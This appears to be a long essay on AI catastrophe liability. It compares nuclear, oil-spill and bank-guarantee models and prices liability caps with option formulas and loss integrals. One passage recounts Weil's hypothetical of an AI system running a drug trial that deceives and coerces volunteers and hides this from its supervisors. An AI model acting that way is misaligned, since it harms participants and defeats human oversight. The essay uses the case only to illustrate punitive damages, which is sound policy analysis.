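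Trout objects that such damages might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause, that correlated harms may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the correlation badly. He suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety measures. I don't dismiss these objections, but a risk-based premium needs an equally uncertain estimate.

 Weil's remedy would also do nothing for the victims of the disaster itself, who would still find the developer $80 billion short.

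### What victims would receive

The fairness argument for a backstop doesn't depend on incentives. People whose bank fails or whose relatives die in an AI disaster didn't agree to the risk and don't share in the developer's profits. Taxpayers are just as innocent, but there are many more of them. Spread over the country's roughly 130 million households, the missing $80 billion comes to about $600 each.

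Some victims could protect themselves by buying their own insurance. Shavell says this would solve the problem in principle if they understood the risk. But few people are likely to be able to estimate their exposure to an AI catastrophe well, and their insurers may exclude such losses.

Defenders of Price-Anderson say it gives the public more than ordinary liability would. Rothwell's *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002) concluded that the act had provided no direct subsidy to the nuclear industry. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, summarizes his reasoning. A company in a hazardous business normally buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds its value. Many nuclear operators were worth less than the Price-Anderson limit, so victims could collect more from the industry's shared coverage than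 from the operator alone.

The comparison depends on how rich the developer is. Under the hypothetical coverage tower from earlier, with a $25 billion cap and no government money, victims of the developer with $20 billion would collect $25 billion instead of $20 billion. Victims of the developer with $400 billion would also collect $25 billion, but without the cap they would have collected $100 billion.

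A shared pool may also be worth less than its face value. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, calculated that a nuclear pool of about $10 billion was worth $7.6 billion, because reactor owners would pay their shares over several years. It added that a serious accident would put all the owners under financial stress, and that some might go bankrupt or persuade the government to let them pay late. An AI pool with five members would be even more fragile, especially if the disaster had already ruined one of them.

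Defenders also claim that a backstop would pay victims faster. Even Heyes, writing in *Regulation*, describes Price-Anderson as a no-fault scheme, and Trout's version of strict liability would waive most of a developer's defenses. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and Shavell's 2005 paper cites a survey of the American tort system in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid. At that rate, victims would receive about $8.4 billion of the $20 billion paid by a bankrupt developer, though a single mass disaster might not follow the average.

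Victims would still have to show that AI caused their losses. Reddy, in a blog post on AI insurance, points out that harm is fairly easy to trace to a reactor, but a biological attack is much harder to trace to a model whose output was one of several steps. Trout's exclusive liability would simplify victims' claims, but it would also protect cloud providers and business partners that may have more money. Shavell recommends nearly the opposite for judgment-proof firms, extending liability to parent companies and others who can control the firms' behavior.

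A federal district court struck down the cap on liability for nuclear accidents in 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the court found that the act limited what victims could recover without making recovery correspondingly easier, and that it encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, reasoning that an assured fund, along with Congress's commitment to act, was a reasonable substitute for an uncertain claim against a utility whose money might soon run out.

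That reasoning is weaker for a rich developer. Even for a poor one, the government could pay victims promptly from a separate fund and still pursue the developer for everything it owns.

### If the government will pay anyway

Trout argues that the government can't avoid paying for relief or a bailout after a disaster. If so, it is already an insurer, but it collects no premiums and sets no conditions.

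In the example, a government that would end up paying the missing $80 billion faces an expected cost of $800 million a year. Suppose it formally promises to cover that amount and charges the developer $800 million a year, or $400 million if the developer takes the precaution. Taxpayers then break even on average. The precaution saves the developer $400 million a year in charges and $100 million in expected losses on its own $20 billion, so the developer buys it.

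Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could require better security and more transparency, and could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

But Congress can require security and transparency without guaranteeing anything. A guarantee might also cost more than the relief Congress would otherwise provide. If Congress would have covered only half of the victims' losses, a backstop that covered them in full would double the public's expected bill unless the premium made up the difference. The two American precedents give little reason to expect that it would, because the nuclear fees were crude and the terrorism program charges little for its protection.

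Relief for victims is also different from a bailout of the developer. A government unwilling to leave families unpaid may still let the company's shareholders lose everything. The argument is most persuasive when a developer is so important to banks, hospitals or the military that the government couldn't let it fail.

For the very worst disasters, a government promise is worth nothing. Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof too if the disaster is human extinction.

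### When insurers withdraw

The remaining argument is that the harm can spread to the rest of the economy. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Deaths account for $14 billion of that and property for $42 billion. The rest came after the attacks, as frightened consumers changed their behavior and insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. They say that besides the stalled construction projects, airlines were grounded because they couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their loans.

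They fear something similar after an AI disaster. Many existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers could face large claims for which they never charged. If insurers then excluded AI from all their policies, businesses might have to stop using it. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. A backstop already in place would give insurers a reason to keep covering AI.

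September 11 is limited evidence for a loss that large. By Trout and colleagues' figures, the total cost was less than three times the direct damage, while several trillion dollars would be more than twenty times. They attribute most of the September 11 losses to fear and don't estimate how much came from the loss of insurance. A backstop wouldn't make people trust AI again. Still, Congress took more than a year to create the terrorism program, and a law passed in advance would have avoided that delay.

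The analogy has another problem. Terrorism insurance covers potential victims, such as building owners and airlines, and insuring them doesn't encourage terrorists. A liability backstop for AI developers would protect the companies that might cause the disaster. The experience after September 11 better supports reinsuring the policies of hospitals, banks and other businesses that an AI disaster could hurt. Businesses that run their own AI agents fall somewhere in between, because a faulty model could harm them, but they could also worsen the damage by using it carelessly.

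## The case for paying victims without relieving developers

The amount victims receive doesn't have to equal the amount the developer pays. Critics of a backstop want the developer to pay for the damage so that it will be careful, and defenders want a guarantee that victims get their money. Both tend to expect one payment to achieve both goals. But the government could pay the victims of a $100 billion disaster in full and still take everything the responsible developer owns. It could also charge the developer in advance for the danger it creates.

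In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He writes that the act makes sense only if liability exists mainly to compensate victims, and he wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of a catastrophe. A third position would keep the act's aim of compensating victims but drop the relief it gives the industry.

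### How decoupling works

Economists call this separation decoupling. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, model an injurer who decides how much to spend on care, c. The chance of an accident, p(c), falls as c rises. After an accident, the victim sues only if the award is larger than the cost of going to trial. The injurer tries to minimize

c + p(c) × F(x) × (y + b)

where x is the award to the victim, y is the injurer's payment, b is the injurer's own legal cost, and F(x) is the chance that the victim sues.

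The amount a victim is awarded affects the injurer only by changing the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose injurers pay $100,000, victims receive all of it, and 60% of victims sue. Leaving aside legal costs, each accident costs the injurer $60,000 on average. If a court made injurers pay $200,000 but cut the victims' award until only 30% sued, the average would still be $60,000. Injurers would be just as careful, and there would be half as many trials.

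Polinsky and Che conclude that the injurer should pay as much as possible, up to a limit set by its wealth or by fairness. The best award to the victim is less than this payment when the harm is small, in which case the government keeps the difference, and more when the harm is large, in which case the government makes up the difference.

The model supports separating what a developer pays from what victims receive, so the developer with $20 billion could lose all of it while its victims receive more. But in the model, larger awards are useful because they persuade more victims to sue, and after a $100 billion disaster nearly everyone with a good claim would sue anyway. Raising the victims' compensation from $20 billion to $100 billion also wouldn't make the developer any more careful, because it would lose everything either way. The reason for paying these victims in full therefore has to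 be fairness.

Deaths provide another reason to separate what a developer pays from what victims receive. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the host says US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Weil says courts tend to use somewhat lower figures, largely because they don't count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. By the agencies' figure, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm. If courts awarded each family $3 million, the developer would owe only $30 billion. Decoupling would let the government charge the developer the full $100 billion without changing the families' awards.

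Polinsky and Che also warn that if victims receive more than the injurer pays, people could invent injuries and collect the difference from the government. That would be a serious problem after an AI disaster that locked millions of people out of their bank accounts, since each claim would be small and hard to check. Guaranteed compensation could also make hospitals and banks less willing to pay for backup systems, though the government could counter this by not covering the first part of their losses.

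### Paying first and suing afterwards

The simplest way to separate victims' compensation from the developer's liability is for the government to pay victims and take over their claims against the developer. Car insurers do the same when they pay for a customer's repairs and then seek the money from the other driver. In the example, victims receive $100 billion. The government sues the developer for that amount, recovers $20 billion and loses the other $80 billion. The $300 million precaution still saves the developer only $100 million a year, so the developer doesn't buy it.

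The developer with $400 billion would have to repay the full $100 billion, so it would still buy the precaution. Paying victims first therefore doesn't weaken any existing deterrent, as long as there is no cap and the government actually sues.

The government could still recover less than the developer's assets are worth. If the developer with $20 billion owed $10 billion to unsecured lenders as well as $100 billion to the government, the government would get about $18 billion. Congress could put the government's claim ahead of the lenders', which would also give lenders a reason to ask about safety. The government might also pay victims without asking who was at fault, then lose its case against the developer because it couldn't prove negligence. And if federal agencies relied on the developer's models, officials might not want to bankrupt it.

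The United States has used a version of this arrangement for oil spills since 1990. *Liability and Compensation Issues*, a Congressional Research Service report on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, describes a system in which the responsible company pays up to a liability cap, where one applies, and a trust fund covers costs above the cap, up to $1 billion per spill. A per-barrel tax on oil largely finances the fund. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*, officials bill responsible companies to recover what the fund has spent.

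The Gulf spill was far too large for this system. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the law could have capped BP's costs at $75 million plus cleanup, but BP told a court it would waive the cap. Under pressure from the Obama administration, BP also set up a $20 billion compensation fund. If BP had successfully invoked the cap, the company and the trust fund together would have provided at most about $1.1 billion for damages, roughly a twentieth of the compensation fund.

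Gulf residents therefore relied on BP's wealth and on political pressure much more than on the trust fund. BP also stayed in business and could pay into its compensation fund over several years. An AI developer might have to shut down the models that caused a disaster and lose much of its income as a result. The per-barrel tax is also a poor model for deterrence, because careful and careless drillers pay the same amount per barrel.

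Some public compensation schemes remove the right to sue. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) uses "net" for no-fault schemes that quickly pay people harmed by AI agents and dispense with liability. He recommends looking for ways to combine such schemes with lawsuits. If a net replaced liability completely, even the developer with $400 billion would save nothing by buying the precaution.

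### A charge before the disaster

A lawsuit can't recover the missing $80 billion from a developer that doesn't have it, but the government can charge the developer for the risk beforehand. As the previous section showed, a fee of $800 million a year that falls to $400 million if the developer takes the precaution makes the precaution worth $500 million a year to the developer. Trout notes that his indemnity fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity may do to others. Such a tax would encourage care even if none of the money went to victims.

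With this fee, the developer would spend $800 million a year: $300 million on the precaution, $400 million on the fee, and $100 million in expected losses of its own. Without the precaution, it would spend $1 billion. The developer with $400 billion faces the same costs under full liability, so a correctly priced fee would solve the judgment-proof problem.

It would also disappoint anyone who wants a backstop to make investment easier, since projects that couldn't cover these costs would end. Trout does see an advantage for developers, because the fee would replace large, uncertain bills with smaller, predictable ones.

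An imprecise fee could still persuade the developer to take the precaution. The precaution costs $200 million more than it saves the developer on its own assets, so the developer would buy it if the fee fell by more than that. Because the precaution reduces the public's expected loss by $400 million, the agency would have to recognize a bit more than half of that reduction when setting the fee. If it recognized only a quarter, the fee would fall by $100 million and the developer would skip the precaution. A fee based on computing power alone wouldn't fall at all, the same flaw that Trout found in the old nuclear fee.

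Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. In the AXRP interview, Weil contrasts it with a carbon tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size may pose very different dangers. If regulators could measure the danger perfectly, he says, they could decide which systems to allow, although a tax might still help if the benefits were uncertain.

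Trout would measure the risk with his survey of experts. Nobody knows whether such a survey could distinguish a good containment system from a mediocre one. But Weil's own program has a similar weakness. He wants developers to carry insurance that grows with the capabilities of their models, and an insurer would need an estimate of the risk to set a price. The insurer would at least have its own money at stake, which is some reason to trust its estimate more.

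Trout recommends using the fees to help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, in which developers would contribute to the projects they wanted and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

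That might be a good way to choose research, but money spent on research can't also go to victims. Even if the government saved every dollar, collecting $80 billion from annual fees of $800 million would take a century, ignoring interest. If the disaster came in the tenth year, taxpayers would have to cover most of the cost.

### Damages for near misses

In his 2024 essay, Weil illustrates his proposed punitive damages for near misses with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all.

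Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average harm of $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would let each participant collect $20 million in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

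S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

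The formula produces the $8 billion award from the previous section, which was enough to make the developer with $20 billion buy a precaution that halved both risks. The minor accident in that example had a 10% chance each year, so if it does $500 million of damage, CT is $50 million. N is $800 million, and the last ratio is 1.

The clinical trial example leaves out part of this calculation by setting total punitive damages equal to the expected harm, which is right only if the smaller accident was almost certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk with $2 billion in expected harm. Punitive damages would have to be $20 billion to account for the 90% chance of no accident. The formula makes this correction when CT is the expected harm, but Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would remove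 the correction.

The scheme also works only if near misses are reasonably common. If the minor accident had a 4% chance each year, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, everything the developer has. If the chance were below 2%, the government could take all of the developer's assets after every near miss and still not make the $300 million precaution worth buying. Weil concedes that his approach doesn't work well if near misses are unlikely. He adds that developers change their behavior because they expect damages, so a developer might become careful before any accident happens. But it would have to believe that one was fairly likely.

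A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. Suppose a filter halves the chance of minor accidents but has no effect on the $100 billion disaster. Under the formula, punitive damages rise to $16 billion per accident and the expected bill stays at $800 million a year, so the design still works. But a filter that stopped every minor accident would eliminate the punitive damages and leave the chance of disaster at 1%. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he worries about this kind of failure.

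Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts require malice or recklessness before awarding them, and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil says courts probably won't make the necessary changes, and that they ignored a related proposal from Polinsky and Shavell, whom he describes as much more prestigious than he is. He has more hope for legislation.

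A statute could also make the awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that increases damages with each item an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary and doubts that it would limit juries' discretion much.

Even if all of this worked, participants in the clinical trial would receive 200 times what they had lost, while the victims of a real disaster would remain $80 billion short. Polinsky and Che describe state laws that suggest a remedy. In 1991, plaintiffs kept 67% of punitive damages in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in some cases, 25% in Iowa, and the rest went to public funds. If the government kept most of each $8 billion award, it could put nearly $800 million a year, on average, toward a guarantee for disaster victims, which is about what the guarantee would cost.

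### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay what a bankrupt one can't. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay the claims of an insolvent one. In the industry pool described earlier, the developer that caused the disaster lost only $5.1 billion. Under Friedman's preferred rule, it would lose everything it had before its rivals paid anything.

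In the example, the developer pays $20 billion and the other four pay $80 billion, or $20 billion each if they split it equally. Victims are fully compensated and taxpayers pay nothing. But if the other four also had only $20 billion each, the disaster would bankrupt the industry. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable increases the largest harm they can compensate less than tenfold. Friedman himself cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

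The precaution still saves the developer itself only $100 million a year, so the pressure to buy it has to come from its rivals. Each rival expects to lose $200 million a year to this developer's disasters, and the precaution would halve that, saving the four rivals $400 million a year in total. They could offer the developer $250 million a year to buy the precaution, and all five companies would be better off. But no rival would pay that much alone, because each would save only $100 million, and each would prefer that the others paid.

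Four companies could probably solve that problem. Friedman suggests they might form mutual insurers that give better coverage to safer members, or agree on safety practices and outside audits. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But developers in a close race seem less likely to show each other enough of their work to judge whether the precautions are any good.

He would also base each company's share on how risky the company is. If the precaution halved a developer's risk score and the others' scores stayed the same, its share of a rival's $80 billion shortfall would fall from a quarter to a seventh, or from $20 billion to about $11 billion. That would be a substantial reward for care. But the inputs he suggests are computing power, parameter count, and revenue from AI products, none of which change when a developer improves its containment.

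Friedman isn't sure that the responsible company should always go bankrupt before its rivals pay, because it might be close to an important safety discovery, or its assets might end up with a less careful owner. But if its rivals started paying after it had lost $10 billion, the precaution would save it only $50 million a year. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would restore part of its incentive to take the precaution if it survived to repay them. His scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable.

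| Policy, for a developer with $20 billion | Disaster victims receive | Others pay | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays, then sues | $100 billion | $80 billion, from taxpayers | $100 million | No |
| The same, with a risk-based fee | $100 billion | $80 billion, from fees and taxpayers | $500 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $20 billion | Nothing | $500 million | Yes, if near misses are common enough |
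| Rivals pay the shortfall | $100 billion, if rivals can pay | $80 billion, from rivals | $100 million | Only if rivals persuade it |

### Charging for the worst disasters

The arrangement in the table's second row comes closest to the third position's promise, and it keeps the developer's own assets at stake. It also requires the most from the government, which has to set a good fee every year and then be willing to ruin a company that has been paying it. Punitive damages could replace the fee if risk proved too difficult to measure beforehand. A legislature might also use both, crediting fees already paid so that developers don't pay twice for the same danger.

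If nobody survives the disaster, payment afterwards can't deter anyone, so any charge has to come earlier. If a developer created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make it pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. At $10 million a life, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is $80 billion. The developer with $20 billion couldn't pay that after a near miss, just as it couldn't pay for the $100 billion disaster.

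A fee due before training would at least stop this developer from going ahead, but at $80 billion it would amount to a ban. Whether the ban was justified would depend on the estimate that the chance is one in a million. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, the right fee would be $800 million, which the developer could pay.

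## How to put a price on a liability cap

To cancel the subsidy in a backstop, the government has to charge a developer what the protection is worth. That was easy to calculate in the earlier examples, which assumed a single disaster of known size and probability, but real disasters could come in many sizes. Economists can price the protection as they would a financial option, or as an insurer would price a policy.

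### A guarantee is a put option

The economist Robert Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, showed that a guarantee of a company's debts works like a put option on its assets. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million and the government guarantees the deposits. If the bank's assets turn out to be worth only $70 million, the government in effect buys them for $90 million and loses $20 million. If they are worth more than $90 million, it pays nothing. In general, it pays

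max(D − A, 0)

where D is the debt and A is the value of the assets when the debt comes due. The owner of a put option with an exercise price of D would receive the same amount.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for pricing options in 1973, and Merton applied it to guarantees. With an interest rate of r and T years until the debt comes due, the guarantee is worth

G = D × e^(−rT) × Φ(−d₂) − A × Φ(−d₁)

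d₁ = [ln(A / D) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here A is the value of the assets today. The volatility, σ, measures how widely their value swings over a year. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Roughly, the first term in G is the debt the guarantor expects to pay, and the second is the value of the assets it expects to get in return.

For a bank with $100 million in assets and $90 million due in a year, with r at zero, the guarantee is worth about $0.7 million if σ is 10% and $3.6 million if σ is 20%. Doubling the volatility therefore makes this guarantee about five times as valuable. More capital lowers its value. If the bank owed only $80 million, the guarantee would be worth $1.2 million at the higher volatility.

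Risk makes the guarantee more valuable because the guarantor bears the bank's worst losses and gets none of its gains. Suppose the bank can choose between safer loans, which have equal chances of being worth $95 million or $105 million, and riskier loans, which have equal chances of being worth $70 million or $130 million. Both kinds are worth $100 million on average. The guarantor never pays if the bank makes the safer loans, but it pays $20 million half the time if the bank makes the riskier ones. Choosing the riskier loans also raises the shareholders' average payoff from $10 million to $20 million.

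Fegatelli (2010), in *The Misconception of the Option Value of Deposit Insurance*, points out that the guarantee pays depositors, not shareholders. Shareholders benefit because depositors stop charging for risk. Without a guarantee, depositors who understood the riskier loans would want a promise of $110 million instead of $90 million, since half the time they would get only $70 million. The shareholders would then average $10 million, the same as with the safer loans.

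The guarantee's value also depends on the time T. *Contingent Claim Analysis of Risk-Based Capital Standards for Banks* (1992), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, treats T as the time until supervisors next check the bank and can declare it insolvent. With r at zero, checking after three months instead of a year lowers the value as much as halving σ would. Merton had assumed a gap between audits because, as he explained in a later paper, constant surveillance is costly.

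A guarantor of AI developers would have the same problem. Trout would update the scale of his indemnity fee only after each survey of experts, perhaps once a year, so the fee wouldn't reflect dangers discovered between surveys. That could be a long wait in a field where, according to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

### From deposits to damages

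Suppose a developer has assets of A = $500 billion and a law caps its liability for one disaster at K = $20 billion. The developer keeps at least A − K, or $480 billion, however much damage the disaster does. The cap is therefore a put option with an exercise price of $480 billion on whatever the developer would have left after paying for the damage in full.

Suppose a developer has $500 billion and its liability is capped at $20 billion. After a $100 billion disaster, it would have $400 billion left without the cap and $480 billion with it, so the cap is worth $80 billion to the developer. After a $600 billion disaster, it would have nothing left without the cap and $480 billion with it, so the cap is worth $480 billion. Victims would go without $580 billion, but $100 billion of that would have gone unpaid even without the cap because the developer didn't have it.

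Limited liability already gives the developer's owners a put option with an exercise price of zero, since they can hand the company to its creditors and walk away. Fegatelli similarly argues that, for banks, what Merton priced is really part of the shareholders' limited liability. A bank's uninsured depositors can demand higher interest for taking on this risk, but the future victims of an AI disaster have no contract with the developer, so they provide the option for free, and the cap raises its exercise price.

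Putting the volatility of a developer's share price into Merton's formula would be a mistake. If that volatility were 50%, the formula would value this cap at about $87 billion a year. That is the price of a guarantee that the company will stay worth at least $480 billion whatever happens, but a liability cap pays nothing if customers leave or a rival releases a better model. The formula also assumes that values change in small steps, while a disaster would cause a large loss at once.

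Even where the method fits better, its estimates vary widely. In *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Acker and Jacewitz applied it to four issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens usually meant to be worth a dollar each. The tokens trade constantly, so their volatility is easy to observe. Yet the estimated price of a guarantee ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents a year per dollar insured, and it jumped for most issuers during the financial turmoil of March 2023. A cap on AI liability is harder to price this way because nothing that trades today moves only with the chance of an AI disaster.

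The option model is still useful for understanding incentives. *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees* (Ritchken, Thomson and Popova, 1995) suggests that economists may have exaggerated moral hazard at banks, because a lender never earns more than the principal and interest on a loan. An AI developer's profits have no such ceiling. If a riskier model wins the market, the owners keep the gain, so this reason for worrying less about moral hazard doesn't apply to AI developers.

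### Adding up the losses above the cap

An insurer would ignore the share price and ask how likely losses of each size are. The developer's yearly relief, meaning the damages it can expect to avoid because of the cap, is

∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = K to x = A

where P(L > x) is the chance that this year's loss, L, exceeds x.

The integral is easier to understand if we divide the range between the cap and the developer's assets into $1 billion slices. The cap saves the developer a full slice only if the loss exceeds the top of that slice. Each slice is therefore worth about $1 billion times the chance of a loss that large, and the integral adds up these values. The earlier examples had a $20 billion cap and a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, so 80 slices lie between the cap and the loss. Each is worth $10 million a year, which makes the total relief $800 million a year.

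The integral stops at A because losses above that fall on other people with or without the cap.

Now let disasters vary in size. The inputs here are invented. Suppose the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.5% a year, and that for larger losses

P(L > x) = 0.5% × ($10 billion / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, sets how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.5, a loss twice as large is about 35% as likely. If α is 1.1, it is about 47% as likely. For any exponent other than 1, the integral works out to

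0.005 × 10^α × (K^(1−α) − A^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

in billions of dollars. To find the expected loss above A, replace K with A and drop the second term in the brackets, which works only if α is greater than 1.

| Expected yearly loss from disasters above $10 billion (invented inputs) | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, up to the $20 billion cap | $79 million | $83 million |
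| Developer's relief, between the cap and its $500 billion in assets | $57 million | $128 million |
| Losses above the developer's assets | $14 million | $338 million |
| Total, before rounding | $150 million | $550 million |

Changing the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 roughly doubles the developer's relief but multiplies losses above the developer's assets by 24. The relief comes from a limited range of losses, so given a 0.5% chance of a loss above $10 billion, it can't exceed $2.4 billion a year. It would reach that figure only if every such loss were at least $500 billion.

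The relief depends more on how often disasters happen. If the chance of a loss above $10 billion were 5% instead of 0.5%, the relief would be $566 million or $1.28 billion, depending on the exponent. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. The losses above A are even more uncertain, because they depend on both that unknown chance and a tail that nobody has observed. With an exponent of 1.1, more than half of the $338 million comes from disasters that would each cost over $100 trillion, nearly the world's yearly output.

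At an exponent of exactly 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, so each doubling of the range adds the same amount to the expected loss, about $35 million a year in this example. The range from $20 billion to $500 billion contains fewer than five doublings, so the relief is $161 million a year. Above $500 billion there is no limit to the number of doublings, so the expected loss is infinite. With an exponent of 0.9, each doubling adds more than the one before, but the relief between $20 billion and $500 billion is still only $203 million a year.

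Losses have a maximum, because no disaster can destroy more than everything there is. But the expected loss above A then depends on the maximum we assume. If it is $100 trillion and the exponent is 1, the expected loss above A is $265 million a year.

The exponent also affects how much each side's argument matters. When it is 1.5, the cap accounts for four-fifths of the expected losses that fall on other people, so removing it would make the developer responsible for most of them. When it is 1.1, the cap accounts for a little over a quarter. The rest are losses beyond the developer's $500 billion, which would go unpaid even under full liability. The faster the probability of a disaster falls with its size, the stronger the critics' objection to caps and the weaker the defenders' point about judgment-proof developers.

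These figures treat the developer's assets as fixed, although a disaster would probably reduce them by driving away customers and investors. If the company lost half its value, the cap would protect only $230 billion, and the relief would fall to $51 million with an exponent of 1.5 or $104 million with 1.1. Raising the cap to $100 billion, with assets at $500 billion, would reduce the relief more, to $17 million or $59 million respectively.

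### The subsidy and the incentive

If the developer gets the cap for free, the relief is its subsidy, but the cap's effect on the developer's incentive to take care has to be calculated separately. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and the developer could halve the chance of disasters of every size. That would save it $68 million a year in expected damages without a cap, but only $40 million with the cap. Charging for the cap may or may not restore the $28 million difference.

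| Terms | Yearly subsidy | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | $68 million |
| Free cap | $57 million | $40 million |
| Cap with a flat premium of $57 million | None | $40 million |
| Cap with a risk-based premium at half price | $28 million | $54 million |
| Cap with a risk-based premium, less a fixed $20 million | $20 million | $68 million |

As before, a flat premium removes the subsidy but not the moral hazard. In the last row, the premium starts at $37 million and falls to $8 million if the developer halves the risk. The developer still receives a subsidy, but it has as much reason to be careful as it would without a cap. Its incentive to be careful depends on how far the premium falls when the risk does, which the government can set separately from the premium's overall level.

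A flat premium that is fair when the government sets it may become too low if the developer then takes more risk. If the developer doubles its risk, the cap is worth $113 million a year, but the premium is still $57 million. The developer would accept the extra risk for any project that earned more than $79 million a year, whereas without a cap it would need $136 million. Banks have the same incentive in the model of Ritchken and colleagues, where the guarantor charges a flat rate per dollar of deposits. When interest rates are certain, the bank gets the most value from the guarantee by making long-term loans to the most heavily indebted firms.

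If the government promised to pay everything above the cap, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $71 million a year with an exponent of 1.5 and $466 million with 1.1. Only $128 million of the $466 million is a subsidy to the developer. The other $338 million would go to victims the developer could never have paid, and taxpayers would still bear that cost if the premium covered only the subsidy. Charging the developer the full $466 million would work only if participation were compulsory, as it is for the insurance described earlier.

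### Prices for AI so far

None of the AI proposals discussed above estimates what a cap would be worth to a developer, though someone may have published such an estimate elsewhere. Economists have made estimates for nuclear operators and banks.

The closest available price for AI is for a small amount of insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, suggests that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking the risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the coverage each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage.

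The article doesn't explain where the 2% comes from, and it bases the $10 million on what developers could plausibly afford. The coverage would also be tiny compared with the range of losses that a liability cap shields developers from. Suppose, generously, that 2% is the yearly chance of a disaster costing more than $500 million. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance of a loss above $10 billion would then be about 0.02%, and the relief from the $20 billion cap would be $2.5 million a year. With an exponent of 1.1, the chance would be about 0.07% and the relief $19 million. The exponent now changes the relief more than sevenfold because it also determines how common the $10 billion disasters are. Even if the bonds were priced reliably, the value of the cap would still be very uncertain.

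The bond estimate raises the question of whether to value the cap at expected damages or at the market price of equivalent coverage. The invented example uses the damages the developer expects to avoid, which come to $57 million. If investors charged five to seven times the expected loss, as AI Frontiers assumes, the same protection would cost between $280 million and $400 million a year. A developer that would otherwise have bought this coverage would save that larger amount, but in practice nobody sells $480 billion of it. Some of the extra charge also reflects how hard it is for private investors to absorb a rare, enormous loss, which a government can absorb more easily.

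### The $100 billion scenario

The disaster described earlier, with $100 billion in direct damage, is the worst case in Trout and colleagues' July 2026 report, not an estimate of the risk. The several trillion dollars in lost US output would build up over five years.

For comparison, the report cites two Cambridge studies of cyber catastrophes, from 2014 and 2015, one of them about a hypothetical attack on the American power grid. Both predate today's AI agents. The report's measure of lost output, "5-year GDP at risk," is supposed to reflect both the probability and the severity of a shock, but the report gives no probability for its own AI disaster scenario.

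If the disaster happened, the $20 billion cap would save the developer $80 billion. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the cap is worth $800 million a year, and if it is one in 10,000, the cap is worth $8 million a year. The scenario is consistent with either probability. The trillions in lost output matter a great deal to the public but add little to the value of the cap, because courts would be unlikely to make a developer pay for a recession.

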